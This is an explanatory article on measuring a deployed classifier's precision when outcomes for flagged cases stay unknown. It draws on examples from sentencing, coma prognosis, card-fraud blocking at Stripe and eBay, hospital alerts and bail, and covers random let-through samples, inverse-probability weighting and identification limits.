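# Estimating a deployed classifier's error rate when the true answer is never learned

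## What precision is and why the true label goes missing

A binary classifier is a program, or any fixed procedure, that sorts cases into those that have some property (positives) and those that lack it (negatives). Banks use classifiers to find fraudulent card payments, courts use them to rate defendants, and online platforms use them to find posts that break the rules. A flagged case is one that the classifier marks as positive, and a flag usually leads to an action, such as blocking the payment or deleting the post. The people who run these systems and the people affected by them have reason to ask how often the flags are wrong. The usual way to find out is to compare each flag with the truth, but for many systems in daily use, the truth about the flagged cases is never learned.

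*State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin Supreme Court decision, describes one such flagged case. Loomis pleaded guilty to attempting to flee a traffic officer and to driving a car without its owner's consent. His presentence report included scores from COMPAS, commercial software that estimates the risk of reoffending by comparing a defendant with data on similar people. He scored as high risk on all three scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under supervision and the risk assessment, and imposed six years of initial confinement.

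The flag was right if Loomis would have committed another crime on probation. He went to prison instead, so we can't observe whether he would have. The judge later explained that the sentence would have been the same without the score. That helped defeat Loomis's appeal, but it doesn't help us judge the flag's accuracy, because he wasn't on probation either way. One unknown outcome would hardly affect an error rate, but the same thing happens in many flagged cases.

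### Four outcomes and four rates

A yes/no classifier can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. *Precision/Recall on Imbalanced Test Data* (Shang, Langlois and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from monitoring email classifiers at Yahoo. Human editors read a random sample of 5,000 emails and decide which ones belong to a category such as invoices or travel. Comparing their answers with the classifier's gives a count for each of the four outcomes.

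| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Truly positive | 138 (true positives) | 108 (false negatives, or misses) |
| Truly negative | 22 (false positives) | 4,732 (true negatives) |

The base rate is the share of all cases that are truly positive (here 246 of 5,000, or 4.9%). Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive (138 of 160, or 86.3%). Recall is the share of truly positive cases that the classifier flags (138 of 246, or 56.1%). The false-positive rate is the share of truly negative cases that the classifier flags (22 of 4,754, or about 0.5%).

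People confuse the false-positive rate with the share of flags that are wrong, and the two can be very different. In this example, the classifier wrongly flagged 22 emails. They are 0.5% of all the negatives, which is the false-positive rate, but 13.8% of all the flags, which is one minus the precision. Someone who hears "a false-positive rate of half a percent" will probably think one flag in two hundred is wrong, when about one in seven is wrong here.

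All four rates depend on the editors. The reference label is the answer that a checker treats as true, and it can be wrong because editors make mistakes.

### Why a laboratory score does not give precision in use

Developers normally measure recall and the false-positive rate on a labelled test set before they release a classifier. Suppose recall is 90% and the false-positive rate is 1%. The classifier's performance on 100,000 live cases still depends on how many of them are positive.

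| Base rate | Positives | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 9,000 | 900 | 91% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 900 | 990 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 90 | 999 | 8% |

The wrong flags hardly change from row to row, because nearly all the cases are negative in any event and 1% of them draw a flag. The correct flags shrink along with the positives. With b for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false-positive rate, the rule is

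precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f).

The effect of prevalence on precision is textbook probability, but it is rarely measured on a real system because that takes a full set of true labels. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026) had such a set in *Prevalence Determines Precision*. They ran one detector of sudden price moves on records of S&P 500 futures and compared its hits with the official dates and times of US economic announcements. On the Federal Reserve's meeting calendar, every time slot contained an announcement, and precision was 100%. On the first Friday of each month, 82% of slots did, and precision was 91%. On a wider set of business days, only 10.5% did, and precision fell to 18%. Someone who averaged the first two results would have expected 95.5%. The detector was a bad one, with a false-positive rate of 36%, but this could not be measured on the Federal Reserve's calendar because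 it contained no negatives.

Huang and colleagues hold that recall and the false-positive rate carry over from one setting to another while precision does not, but their own counts only partly support this. The detector caught 90% of the announcements on the Federal Reserve's calendar and about two thirds of those in the other two settings. The formula predicted precision in the hardest setting very well (17.7% against 18.3% measured), but it used the recall from that same setting, which an operator without labels would not have. The false-positive rate can also change. If the 1% in the table above turns out to be 2% on live cases, precision drops from 91% to 83% at the high base rate, and from 8% to 4% at the low one.

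A classifier with low precision can still be a good one. Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It*, trained a model on police records of almost 644,000 people in Chicago to predict who would be shot in the next 18 months. Of the 500 people with the highest predicted risk, 13% were shot. Heller and colleagues call this accuracy "strikingly high", and it is for such a rare event. But if we treat the list as a yes/no prediction that each of the 500 would be shot, about 435 of those predictions were wrong. That many errors are acceptable in a programme that offers help to the people on the list, but not in one that locks them up.

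At a hearing in the Loomis case, the defence's expert witness, David Thompson, objected that the court did not know whether the software compared defendants with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. His objection was partly about base rates, because people with the same score may reoffend often in one population and much less often in another.

An operator who knew the base rate among live cases could put it into the formula and get a fair estimate of precision. But the base rate is the share of those cases that are truly positive, so finding it requires the missing labels.

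### Four reasons for a missing label, and one for a late one

Much of the work on monitoring classifiers assumes that true labels are expensive but obtainable. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026), for instance, assumes an oracle that reveals the true label of any case on request, so the only problem is how to use a limited number of requests. The classifiers discussed here often have no such oracle, for reasons that differ and that affect what can be done about it.

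Sometimes the action prevents the outcome. Loomis's imprisonment is one example. A refused loan is another, because a person who never received the money can neither repay it nor default. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes this sequence: the decision-maker publishes a model, sees a person's features, decides, and learns the outcome only if the decision was to accept. Statisticians use the term "selective labels" for outcomes that appear only after one of the possible decisions. The paper adds that a policy in use may also change how people behave. If outreach workers in Chicago steer a man on the list of 500 out of danger, the records will show his flag as an error even though it was right.

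A medical example shows how much damage this can do to an evaluation. Many patients are in a coma after a cardiac arrest, and when doctors see no prospect of recovery, the family usually agrees to withdraw life support. The patient then dies, and nobody learns whether they would have woken. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer (*Perils of Label Indeterminacy*, 2025) studied 2,676 comatose cardiac arrest patients at one American hospital, of whom 1,650 had died after withdrawal. They built ten models to predict recovery, which differed only in how they treated those 1,650. One left them out, one assumed none would have recovered, one gave each the outcome of the most similar patient whose treatment had continued, and others used the estimates of an expert panel.

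The ten models performed almost identically on the patients with known outcomes, all scoring between 0.921 and 0.927 on the usual measure of how well a model ranks recoveries above non-recoveries, where 1 is perfect. Their predictions for the 1,650 patients with unknown outcomes differed widely. Doctors often use a 1% chance of recovery as the threshold for withdrawing treatment, and the share of these patients who fell below it ranged from 0.6% under one model to 52% under another. One model gave patient PUH-2015-150 a chance of recovery above 70%, while another gave a chance below 5%. A test on the known cases could not have identified the better model, and there were no other cases to test on.

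Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, had the same problem with 2,497 patients, 1,429 of whom had no usable outcome. They found that pulling their model's predictions towards experts' guesses on the unknown cases generally made it less accurate on the known ones. They also warn against counting every patient whose treatment was withdrawn as a non-recovery, because a model trained that way largely learns when doctors have withdrawn treatment in the past.

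Sometimes acting on a flag destroys the evidence of whether it was correct. If software lists a man as a member of an armed group, he either is or is not a member on that day. But if a strike then kills him and burns his phone and papers, the evidence that would show which is gone. An investigation before the strike could have settled his status, whereas no investigation before sentencing can show what a defendant would have done on probation.

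Sometimes the true answer is missing because nobody checks, or because the evidence has faded by the time someone does. Doctors have long known a version of this problem as verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), which concerns the prediction of acute coronary syndrome (a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart) from heart tracings, traces the idea to work from 1983. A hospital gives the definitive test only to some patients, depending on how they look, the doctor's judgement and what the hospital can afford. If the flagged patients who get the test look sicker than those who don't, the share of flags confirmed among them will be higher than the share that are correct among all flagged patients. Loomis's case also has a missing answer. The state believed that he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, and he denied it. The plea agreement dismissed those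 charges, so no trial tested the matter, and the judge took the state's version as true for sentencing.

Sometimes the true label is only a matter of judgement. Whether a comment is "toxic" depends on who reads it. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that developers often collect several people's opinions on each item, that different ways of combining them produce different labels, and that an average may mean nothing when the readers hold different worldviews. Precision then measures agreement with a particular panel under a particular rule for combining its opinions. This reason can overlap with the others, as it does for the coma patients. There may well be a fact about whether a given patient would have woken, but nobody can observe it, so the researchers used three expert opinions per patient and had to choose how to combine them. Training on all three opinions put 6.7% of the withdrawn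 patients below the 1% line, while training on only the most optimistic one put 0.6% there.

A late label is a much smaller problem than one that never arrives. If a borrower took out a loan last week, the lender only has to wait to see whether they default, and there are decent ways to estimate the error rate in the meantime. Białek, Kuberski and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, start from older cases whose labels are known. They give more weight to the old cases that resemble the current ones, work out what share of cases at each score turned out positive, and apply those shares to the current scores to get an expected error rate. This method beat its rivals in tests on more than 900 combinations of datasets and models built from US census data. It assumes that a case with given features is as likely to be positive now as it was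 then, which a lender can check only because the labels arrive within a year or so. Where labels never arrive, the older labelled cases may also be unrepresentative, since they are the ones on which the action was not taken.

### What a random sample can establish

If a reviewer can establish the truth about any flagged case, but doing so takes effort, precision can be estimated from a random sample, in which every flagged case has the same chance of selection. If the reviewer checks 100 sampled cases and finds 95 correct, the best estimate of precision is 95%, but another sample might have had 92 or 98 correct. A confidence interval is the range of true values that are reasonably compatible with the sample. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that produces an interval containing the true value for about 95 of every 100 samples.

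NIST's *Confidence intervals*, a page in the US standards agency's statistics handbook, gives a formula due to Edwin Wilson that works well for nearly any sample size. With p for the observed share, n for the sample size and z = 1.96 for a 95% interval, the limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

For 95 correct out of 100, this gives an interval of about 89% to 98%. The interval correctly extends further below 95% than above it, because precision cannot exceed 100%. The simpler formula in many textbooks, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), can exceed that limit, as it does at the upper end for 99 correct out of 100.

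If the reviewer checks 1,000 cases and finds 950 correct, the interval narrows to about 93.5% to 96.2%, so checking ten times as many cases makes it roughly a third as wide. The total number of flags hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so checking 100 cases out of 50,000 gives about as precise an estimate as checking 100 out of five million. The calculation assumes that the sample was random and that the reviewer was right about every case. A spot check, meaning a review of a small sample of flagged cases, is worth little if either assumption fails, and there is reason to doubt both in military targeting.

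Finding no errors in a sample doesn't show that there are none. If the true error rate is e, the chance that n random cases contain no error is (1 − e)ⁿ. The largest e that still leaves a 5% chance of such a sample is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This result is called the rule of three. Zero errors in 100 cases are therefore compatible with an error rate of up to 3%, according to *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, which cautions that the rule needs at least 30 observations. Drug regulators use the rule too. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, when a side effect never appears in a trial, the upper limit on its frequency is three divided by the number of patients. If a classifier has flagged 200,000 people, a random sample of 100 with no errors is compatible with up to 6,000 mistakes.

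Checking only the flagged cases measures precision but not recall, because the misses are all among the unflagged cases. In the email example, editors who read only the 160 flagged emails would measure precision correctly but wouldn't find any of the 108 misses. As far as they could tell, any number of the other 4,840 emails, from none to all, could contain invoices, so recall could be anywhere from 3% to 100%.

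To estimate recall, they would also have to read many unflagged emails. Shang and colleagues sample flagged and unflagged items separately, then scale the results up to the full size of each group. A sample of 160 unflagged emails would contain three or four misses on average. If it happens to contain two, the recall estimate is near 70%, and if it contains five, near 48%.

With selective labels, the missing outcomes are often those of the cases that were flagged. Courts can see whether the people they release commit new crimes, so they can count the misses. They cannot count the correct flags among the people they lock up. Precision and recall are both unknown as a result, because calculating either one requires the number of correct flags.

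### Why more cases of the same kind do not help

Checking more cases narrows a wide confidence interval, but it doesn't solve the problem of missing labels. A wide interval is a statistical problem, while missing labels are an identification problem. The economist Manski (2022), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, takes this distinction from a 1949 article by Tjalling Koopmans. Statistical problems come from the limited size of a sample and shrink as the sample grows, but identification problems would remain even with unlimited data of the same kind.

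Overall precision equals the precision among flags that someone can check times their share of all flags, plus the precision among flags that nobody can check times their share (adapted from Manski's 2003 *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*). More data improve the estimate of every quantity except the precision among the uncheckable flags. If 40% of the first hundred flags are uncheckable and the process stays the same, about 40% of the first million will be too. Without further assumptions, the data give only a range for overall precision, as wide as the share of missing labels. Extra cases can even mislead, because the interval around the precision of the checkable flags shrinks until the estimate looks exact.

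Researchers commonly deal with missing labels by dropping the unlabelled cases or filling in plausible values. Manski (2006), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, objects that both methods produce a single figure only by making an untestable assumption. Dropping the unlabelled cases requires assuming that their labels went missing at random, which is hard to believe of defendants whom judges chose to jail or patients whose doctors chose to stop treatment. Manski's general rule is that stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible.

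The only option besides making assumptions is to collect a different kind of data. A bank that blocks every suspicious payment could let through a few chosen at random, since it would learn nothing about them by blocking more.

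## Payment fraud: letting a random share of blocked payments through

A bank can learn a lot from a few released payments because cardholders dispute charges they didn't make. When a thief buys a television online with a stolen card number, the shop and the bank see an ordinary purchase. Weeks later the cardholder finds it on a statement and disputes it, and the bank takes the money back from the shop in a reversal called a chargeback. Payment companies use chargebacks as their reference label, counting a payment as fraud if it ends in one and as legitimate otherwise.

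When a payment goes through, its label comes late. Michael Manapat, in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* (2018), a talk about fraud detection at the payment company Stripe, said that a cardholder might take a week or two months to notice a bad charge, so Stripe left a gap of 60 days between the newest data it used and the day a model went live. The wait does end, because card issuers set a deadline for chargebacks, as Tax, de Vries and colleagues point out in *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021). But a blocked payment never gets a label, because no money moves and the cardholder has nothing to dispute.

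Blocked payments can outnumber approved ones. In *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a fraud model for eBay on about 2.06 million labeled approved payments and 3.91 million unlabeled blocked ones.

### Why the next model looks worse

Manapat describes Stripe's experience, using approximate dates. At the end of 2013, the company trained a model on that year's payments, tested it on October's and got good results. It then blocked every payment that the model scored above 50 out of 100. A year later, it trained a new model on newer payments, with the same features, algorithm and amount of data. The new model did much worse in the test and then also did badly in use.

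Criminals do change their methods, but Manapat doesn't think that explains such a large drop. The old model had spent a year blocking the fraud it could recognise, and none of those payments got a label. The new model therefore had less fraud to learn from, and what remained was mostly the kind the old model missed. In the abstract of an earlier talk with the same title, Manapat warned that a model trained this way will lean towards catching the leftover fraud. If the company then replaced the old model with the new one, the fraud the old model used to block could come back.

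Published tests of fraud models also leave out blocked payments. The benchmark in *SR-Fraud* (2026) consists of 16,140 payments that earlier checks had allowed, 813 of them fraudulent. The company kept all the fraudulent payments but only some of the legitimate ones, so fraud is more common in the benchmark than in production, and a model's precision differs between the two.

Qu and colleagues tried to make up for the missing outcomes with the newest model's risk scores. Their training method rewards a policy for blocking a previously blocked payment if the newest model gives it a high score. On payments from the following months, the policy beat eBay's older model by an average of 6.8 percentage points of precision, weighted by payment amount. But that precision was calculated from chargebacks, which blocked payments can't have. Qu and colleagues also warn against treating the scores as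 truth, since they may repeat the old system's mistakes.

### Releasing 5% at random

Stripe chose to get real labels by occasionally letting through payments that its rule would block. In the simplest version, each payment that scores above 50 has a 5% chance of being let through. These payments form a let-through sample, which is a set of flagged cases that an operator randomly exempts from the usual action to see how they turn out. Manapat illustrates the method with invented figures for a million payments.

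| | Score of 50 or less | Score above 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| Payments allowed, so outcome known | 900,000 | 5,000 |
| Fraud among these | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| Estimated fraud in the whole column | 10,000 | 80,000 |

Of the 5,000 released payments, 4,000 were fraudulent, so the estimated precision is 80%. Wilson's formula from the previous section gives a 95% confidence interval of 78.9% to 81.1%. A shop with only 100 released payments, 80 of them fraudulent, would get the same estimate with an interval of 71% to 87%.

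To calculate recall, Stripe also needs the number of frauds it caught. It released one flagged payment in 20, so each released payment represents 20, and the 4,000 frauds among them represent 80,000. Another 10,000 frauds scored 50 or less, went through and ended in disputes. So recall is 80,000 out of 90,000, or 89%. The interval is narrow (88.7% to 89.0%) because Stripe counted all the missed frauds and had to estimate only the caught ones.

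The 1,000 legitimate payments in the sample represent 20,000 that Stripe would have wrongly blocked under the rule. Those 20,000 are 2.2% of all legitimate payments but 20% of flagged payments. This difference matters when interpreting Stripe's published figures. In *How we built it*, an engineering article from about 2023, a Stripe engineer says that the company wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments and that about one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent. He doesn't say how Stripe measured either figure. At those rates, a million payments would include about 1,000 frauds and about 1,000 wrong blocks. Even if the system caught every fraud, only half of its blocks would be correct, and if it caught 80% of fraud, 44% would be correct. Precision would be higher if the one in 1,000 counts only the fraud that gets past the system, but the article doesn't make this clear.

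Stripe also uses the released payments to train and test the next model, giving each one a weight of 20 so that the data resemble what would have arrived if it had blocked nothing.

### Releasing fewer payments as the score rises

Releasing 5% of blocked payments at every score wastes money. A payment with a score of 100 is almost certainly fraud, so releasing it is expensive and teaches Stripe little, while a payment with a score of 51 could be either fraudulent or legitimate. Stripe therefore lowered the chance of release as the score rose. It released many payments at 51, fewer at 80, and perhaps one in 1,000 or one in 10,000 at 100.

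The raw share of fraud in such a sample would understate precision, because the sample contains too many borderline payments. Inverse-probability weighting corrects for this by counting each released payment as one divided by its chance of release. Let pᵢ be the chance of release for payment i, and let yᵢ be 1 if the payment is fraudulent and 0 if it is legitimate. With probability pᵢ the payment goes through and adds yᵢ/pᵢ to a running total. Otherwise it adds nothing. On average it adds pᵢ × yᵢ/pᵢ = yᵢ, which is what it would have added if Stripe could see every outcome. The total therefore gives the right number of frauds on average, whatever shape the release curve has. The sum of 1/pᵢ estimates the number of flagged payments in the same way, so

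estimated precision = (sum of yᵢ/pᵢ) / (sum of 1/pᵢ),

where both sums run over the released payments above the threshold. The method needs two things. Stripe must know every pᵢ, which it does because it sets them and writes them in a log. And no pᵢ can be zero, because a kind of payment that never goes through can't stand for anything.

Manapat's example comes from such a log.

| Payment | Score | Chance of going through | Result | Outcome | Weight |
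|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | allowed | legitimate | 1 |
| B | 45 | 1 | allowed | fraud | 1 |
| C | 55 | 0.30 | blocked | unknown | none |
| D | about 60 | 0.25 | allowed | legitimate | 4 |
| E | 65 | 0.20 | allowed | fraud | 5 |

Payment C is excluded because nobody saw its outcome, which leaves four rows. Payments D and E score above 50 and have a combined weight of 4 + 5 = 9. Of these two, only E is fraudulent, so precision is 5/9, or 56%. The two frauds, B and E, have a combined weight of 6, and only E scores above 50, so recall is 5/6, or 83%.

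### Testing thresholds that nobody has used

The same four rows show what would have happened at other thresholds, including ones that Stripe never tried.

| Block payments above | Weight blocked | Fraud weight blocked | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 6 | 60% | 100% |
| 50 | 9 | 5 | 56% | 83% |
| 62 | 5 | 5 | 100% | 83% |

The same method also works for a new model. An analyst scores every logged payment with the new model, picks a threshold and adds up the weights. The analyst can evaluate any number of candidates from one log, whereas an A/B test compares only the versions a company runs on live customers. The log can't show how criminals would respond to a new threshold, because everyone in it was responding to the old one.

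Four rows are too few to decide anything. To find the margin of error on a real log, Manapat uses the bootstrap. Each of perhaps 1,000 rounds draws as many rows as the log contains, at random and with repeats allowed, and recomputes precision. The spread of the results shows how far off the estimate could be.

### When one payment counts as 10,000

Stripe used these weights to track precision and recall over a moving 90-day window. Its first chart fluctuated wildly because the release curve was steep. A payment with a 1 in 10,000 chance of release got a weight of 10,000 if it was released, so the estimate jumped when that payment entered the window and again when it left.

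A very low release chance makes the estimate unstable. A fraudulent payment adds 1/p to the total with probability p and nothing otherwise, so its contribution has a variance of (1 − p)/p. That is 19 for a release chance of 5% and 9,999 for one in 10,000. Suppose 10,000 of the 100,000 flagged payments have a score of 100 and Stripe releases each with a chance of one in 10,000, so it expects to release one. Suppose also that it has a good estimate for the other 90,000, of which 70,000 are fraud. If the one released payment is fraudulent, estimated precision is 80,000 out of 100,000, or 80%. If it is one of the rare legitimate ones, the estimate is 70%. In more than a third of such windows, Stripe would release none of the 10,000, and the estimate would be 78%, based only on the other 90,000 payments.

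The curve doesn't need to be that steep. A standard result in survey sampling is that the chance of release should be proportional to the standard deviation of outcomes at each score, divided by the square root of what a release costs. This holds if the analyst estimates each band of scores separately and then adds up the estimates. If one band is 99% fraud and another is 50% fraud, with payments of the same size, the release rate in the 99% band should be about a seventh of the rate in the 50% band. One in 10,000 is far lower than that, and Manapat says Stripe's real curve was much flatter than the one he drew.

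Insurers have the opposite incentive. Investigating a claim reveals the truth and catches any fraud at the same time, so insurers gain the most from investigating the claims most likely to be fraudulent. But *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) argues that always investigating the claims with the highest predicted risk can stop a model from learning properly. It proposes picking claims at random, with a higher chance for those that look more fraudulent.

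### Withholding hospital alerts at random

Hospitals can use the same design for alerts. Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, built three models that predict the result of a blood test (hematocrit, troponin or sodium) when a doctor orders it. If a model predicts the result with near certainty, an alert suggests skipping the test. When the doctor skips it, the hospital never learns whether the model was right.

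The easy cases disappear from the data first, as they did at Stripe, so a working model seems to get worse. Corbin and colleagues proposed withholding a random 5% of alerts and giving a weight of 20 to each test that went ahead because its alert was withheld. They checked this on 10,000 past orders for each test, where they knew every result and could hide the ones that an alert would have prevented. Without weights, the usual measure of how well a model ranks cases was up to 20% too low, which they thought might lead a hospital to scrap a good tool. With weights, it matched the true value at every alert threshold they tried. The estimates became noisier as they withheld fewer alerts.

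They also measured precision in simulations on artificial data. The true precision was 75%. The unweighted estimate was 63% when hard cases were more likely to have a label, and 85% when easy cases were. Weighting brought both estimates back to 75%, with a somewhat wider interval.

Corbin and colleagues advise against replacing the lottery with cases where doctors ignored an alert and ordered the test anyway. Doctors override alerts for reasons that may not appear in the patient's record, so nobody can work out the right weight for these cases. Corbin and colleagues treat the test results as missing even when the hospital has them.

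All of this was a simulation with past records, but randomly withholding alerts from doctors is feasible in practice. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes a trial across 15 primary care clinics in which researchers randomly assigned doctors to see or not see alerts about patients with kidney disease and high blood pressure. The trial measured whether the alerts helped patients. A hospital could use the same kind of comparison group to measure precision if it logged the alerts that doctors didn't see.

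### What a dispute gets wrong

The let-through sample provides a proxy label, such as a cardholder's dispute, in place of the missing true label. This proxy misses fraud when cardholders don't notice a fraudulent charge, and it wrongly marks a payment as fraud when they dispute a purchase they made themselves, because they forgot it or want their money back. In *Train, Evaluate, Repeat*, Leela Senthil Nathan describes choosing a fraud label that works for all merchants as one of three major problems in building Stripe's system.

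These errors can distort the recall estimate more than the precision estimate. Suppose that in Manapat's example the 4,000 and the 10,000 are counts of disputes, that 5% of real frauds go undisputed, and that cardholders wrongly dispute 1% of legitimate payments. The sample of 5,000 would then contain about 4,200 real frauds, so precision would be 84% instead of 80%. But 1% of the roughly 900,000 payments below the threshold is about 9,000 false disputes. Only about 1,060 of those payments would be real fraud, and recall would be near 99% instead of 89%.

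A dispute is still a fairly good proxy for fraud, because the cardholder normally knows whether they made the purchase and doesn't know the payment's score. In other fields, the action taken on a score can distort the proxy.

### Criminals who try again

The formulas assume that payments are independent, and Manapat says they probably aren't. Stolen card numbers cost about $5 to $20 each, and a criminal whose payment fails will often try again. If Stripe gave each blocked attempt an independent 5% chance of going through, someone who tried ten times would have a 40% chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts would also make the sample less informative. If the 5,000 released payments came from 500 people with ten payments each, and each person's payments were either all fraudulent or all legitimate, the interval for precision would widen from about 79–81% to about 76–83%.

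Manapat's solution is to randomise whole sessions, so that Stripe either allows or blocks all of a shopper's attempts in a session. A criminal can still start a new session with a new card.

Tax and colleagues, who worked at Booking.com, report that fraudsters occasionally repeat old attacks to see whether the company still catches them. Randomly letting one of these payments through could persuade a fraudster that the old method works again. The release rate should therefore be low enough that an attack still fails nearly every time.

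### What the sample costs and how quickly it ages

Tax and colleagues describe control groups of approved payments as a common solution in e-commerce, but a costly one because it deliberately lets some fraud through. Manapat gives the example of a risk team that budgets $10,000 a month for this fraud. If the average fraudulent payment is $50, the budget covers 200 of them. At a precision of 80%, the team can therefore release 250 blocked payments a month, which gives an interval for precision of about 75% to 84%. Three months of data narrow it to about 77% to 83%. The net cost is smaller than the budget because the released payments that turn out to be legitimate are sales the shop would otherwise have lost. But the shop normally bears the loss when a customer disputes a charge, so unless the payment company covers that loss, the shops are paying for the company's measurements.

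Waiting for disputes is also a problem because precision can change quickly. At eBay, Qu and colleagues found that the older model's precision at a fixed recall of 80%, counting by money, fell from 61% in April 2026 to 19% in May. Deng (2026) proves in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* that no amount of past auditing can certify a current error rate without an assumption about how fast it changes. The labels for today's payments haven't arrived, so the data in hand would look the same whether all of today's blocks were right or all were wrong.

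Deng's solution is to state the assumption and add it to the margin of error. Suppose a company's 90-day let-through sample ended 60 days ago, so the average payment in it is 105 days old. From that sample, the company estimates that at most 21.1% of its flags are wrong. If it assumes this share rises by at most one percentage point a month, it should use an upper limit of about 24.6% today. Someone has to choose the one-point limit before looking at the results, and the data can't confirm it.

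Deng also estimated the analysts' workload. In his simulations, analysts did the audits, and he assumed their reviews would reveal whether a payment was fraudulent. On one public set of card payments, and assuming no drift, the system could handle 67% of cases automatically. The analysts' workload still equaled 46% of all cases, because they handled the remaining 33% and audited some of the automated ones. Fewer audits delayed the point at which the company could trust the system, but beyond a certain rate, additional audits created more work than they saved.

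### Where random release is off limits

According to its documentation page *Control traffic*, the payment company Adyen settles a very small random share of payments whatever their risk score, and shops can see which ones. Adyen excludes payments of €2,000 or more, payments refused several times in a row, payments from high-risk countries, and payments that match a shop's own block list or trust list. These exclusions limit losses and make the system harder to probe, but they also prevent the sample from measuring precision for some of the flags that matter most. If 30% of a shop's blocks fell into the excluded groups and precision was 80% among the rest, overall precision could be anywhere between 56% and 86%.

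Some payments are left out of the random release for legal reasons. A bank that suspects a payment is going to a person under sanctions can't send it to find out, because sending it may be an offence. In that case an investigator can often check the recipient's identity without releasing the money. Tocker (2022), writing from Meta in *Virtual Control Group*, says that product or regulatory constraints often rule out control groups in systems that police financial abuse, but doesn't name a law.

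Tocker's alternative is to match each blocked payment with approved ones that have a similar predicted chance of fraud and to use their outcomes instead. He tested this on public card data by treating the 100 riskiest payments as blocked and comparing his estimates with their known outcomes. The estimated share of fraud was typically off by three or four percentage points. Inverse-probability weighting did much worse in his simulations, with a typical error of over 13 points and 95% intervals that contained the true value only about a quarter of the time. This isn't evidence against Stripe's method, because Tocker had to estimate the probabilities from a rule that always blocked some payments and never blocked others, without the randomness that weighting requires. Matching assumes that blocked payments are as likely to be fraudulent as approved ones with similar predictions, which may not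 be true.

Companies can sometimes experiment with a milder action than blocking. Deliveroo, a food delivery company, describes in *3DS rule experimentation and optimization* (2023) how it exempted a random group of users from rules that made them confirm a payment with their bank, and compared them with users who still had to. When such a rule wrongly flags a payment, the customer has to complete an extra step, and the company still sees what happens to the payments that go ahead.

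In medicine, ethics limits when alerts can be randomly withheld. Withholding an alert about a pointless blood test would do a patient little harm, but withholding one about sepsis could be fatal. In *DEPLOYR*, Corbin, Maclay and colleagues (2023) describe a system they built at Stanford that can randomise whether a doctor sees a model's output. They suggest randomised studies only under equipoise, meaning real uncertainty about whether the output helps. So a hospital can no longer justify withholding an alert once it has good evidence that the alert works, even though it still needs to know how often the alert is wrong. In *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026) prefer randomisation where it is ethical and affordable.

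One option is to collect the labels before anyone acts on the predictions. Corbin, Maclay and colleagues ran 12 models silently, recording predictions that doctors never saw, and found that performance differed from estimates based on past records. For monitoring after alerts begin, *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) proposes tracking calibration among untreated patients, for example by checking whether about 30% of those with a predicted risk of 30% fall ill. This doesn't require knowing how often doctors treat each kind of patient, but it does require assumptions about why they treat some and not others, and it doesn't work for groups they always treat.

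Courts can't easily release a random share of the defendants they consider dangerous, so researchers have relied instead on the fact that some judges release more people than others.

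## Bail and lending: outcomes seen only for people released or approved

Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The decision depends partly on whether the judge expects the defendant to miss a court date or commit a crime. If the judge jails the defendant, no one learns whether that forecast was right, just as no one learns whether a refused loan applicant would have repaid. Himabindu Lakkaraju, Jon Kleinberg and their co-authors named this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017).

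"Detain" and "refuse" are flags, whether a person or a program issues them. The precision of "detain" is the share of jailed defendants who would have failed if released, where failing means missing court or doing whatever else the court wants to prevent. Let a be the share of defendants that a judge releases, f the share of all defendants who go home and fail, and b the base rate, meaning the share who would fail if everyone went home. Those who would fail are either among the released or among the jailed, so

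precision of "detain" = (b − f) / (1 − a).

Court records show how many defendants were released and how many of those failed, but not b, the share of all defendants who would fail if released. Suppose a judge releases 70 of every 100 defendants and 12 of the 70 fail. If b is 15%, three of the 30 detentions were right, and precision is 10%. If b is 30%, 18 were right, and precision is 60%. The judge's records would be the same in both cases.

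### Borrowing outcomes from similar people

*Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) uses the term "known good-bad" for dropping everyone without an outcome. This approach can't give the precision of "detain", because it leaves out everyone in jail. Analysts therefore often impute the missing outcomes, filling them in from released defendants with the same recorded features.

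Let Y be 1 if a defendant would fail when released, D be 1 if the judge releases them, and X stand for the recorded features. Imputation is valid if, for every value x,

P(Y = 1 | X = x, D = 0) = P(Y = 1 | X = x, D = 1).

Imputation assumes that jailed and released defendants with the same record carry the same risk. This assumption is called ignorability, or no unmeasured confounders. Imputation also needs the probability of release, P(D = 1 | X = x), to be above zero for every record x, so that each jailed defendant has some released counterparts. This condition is called overlap or positivity.

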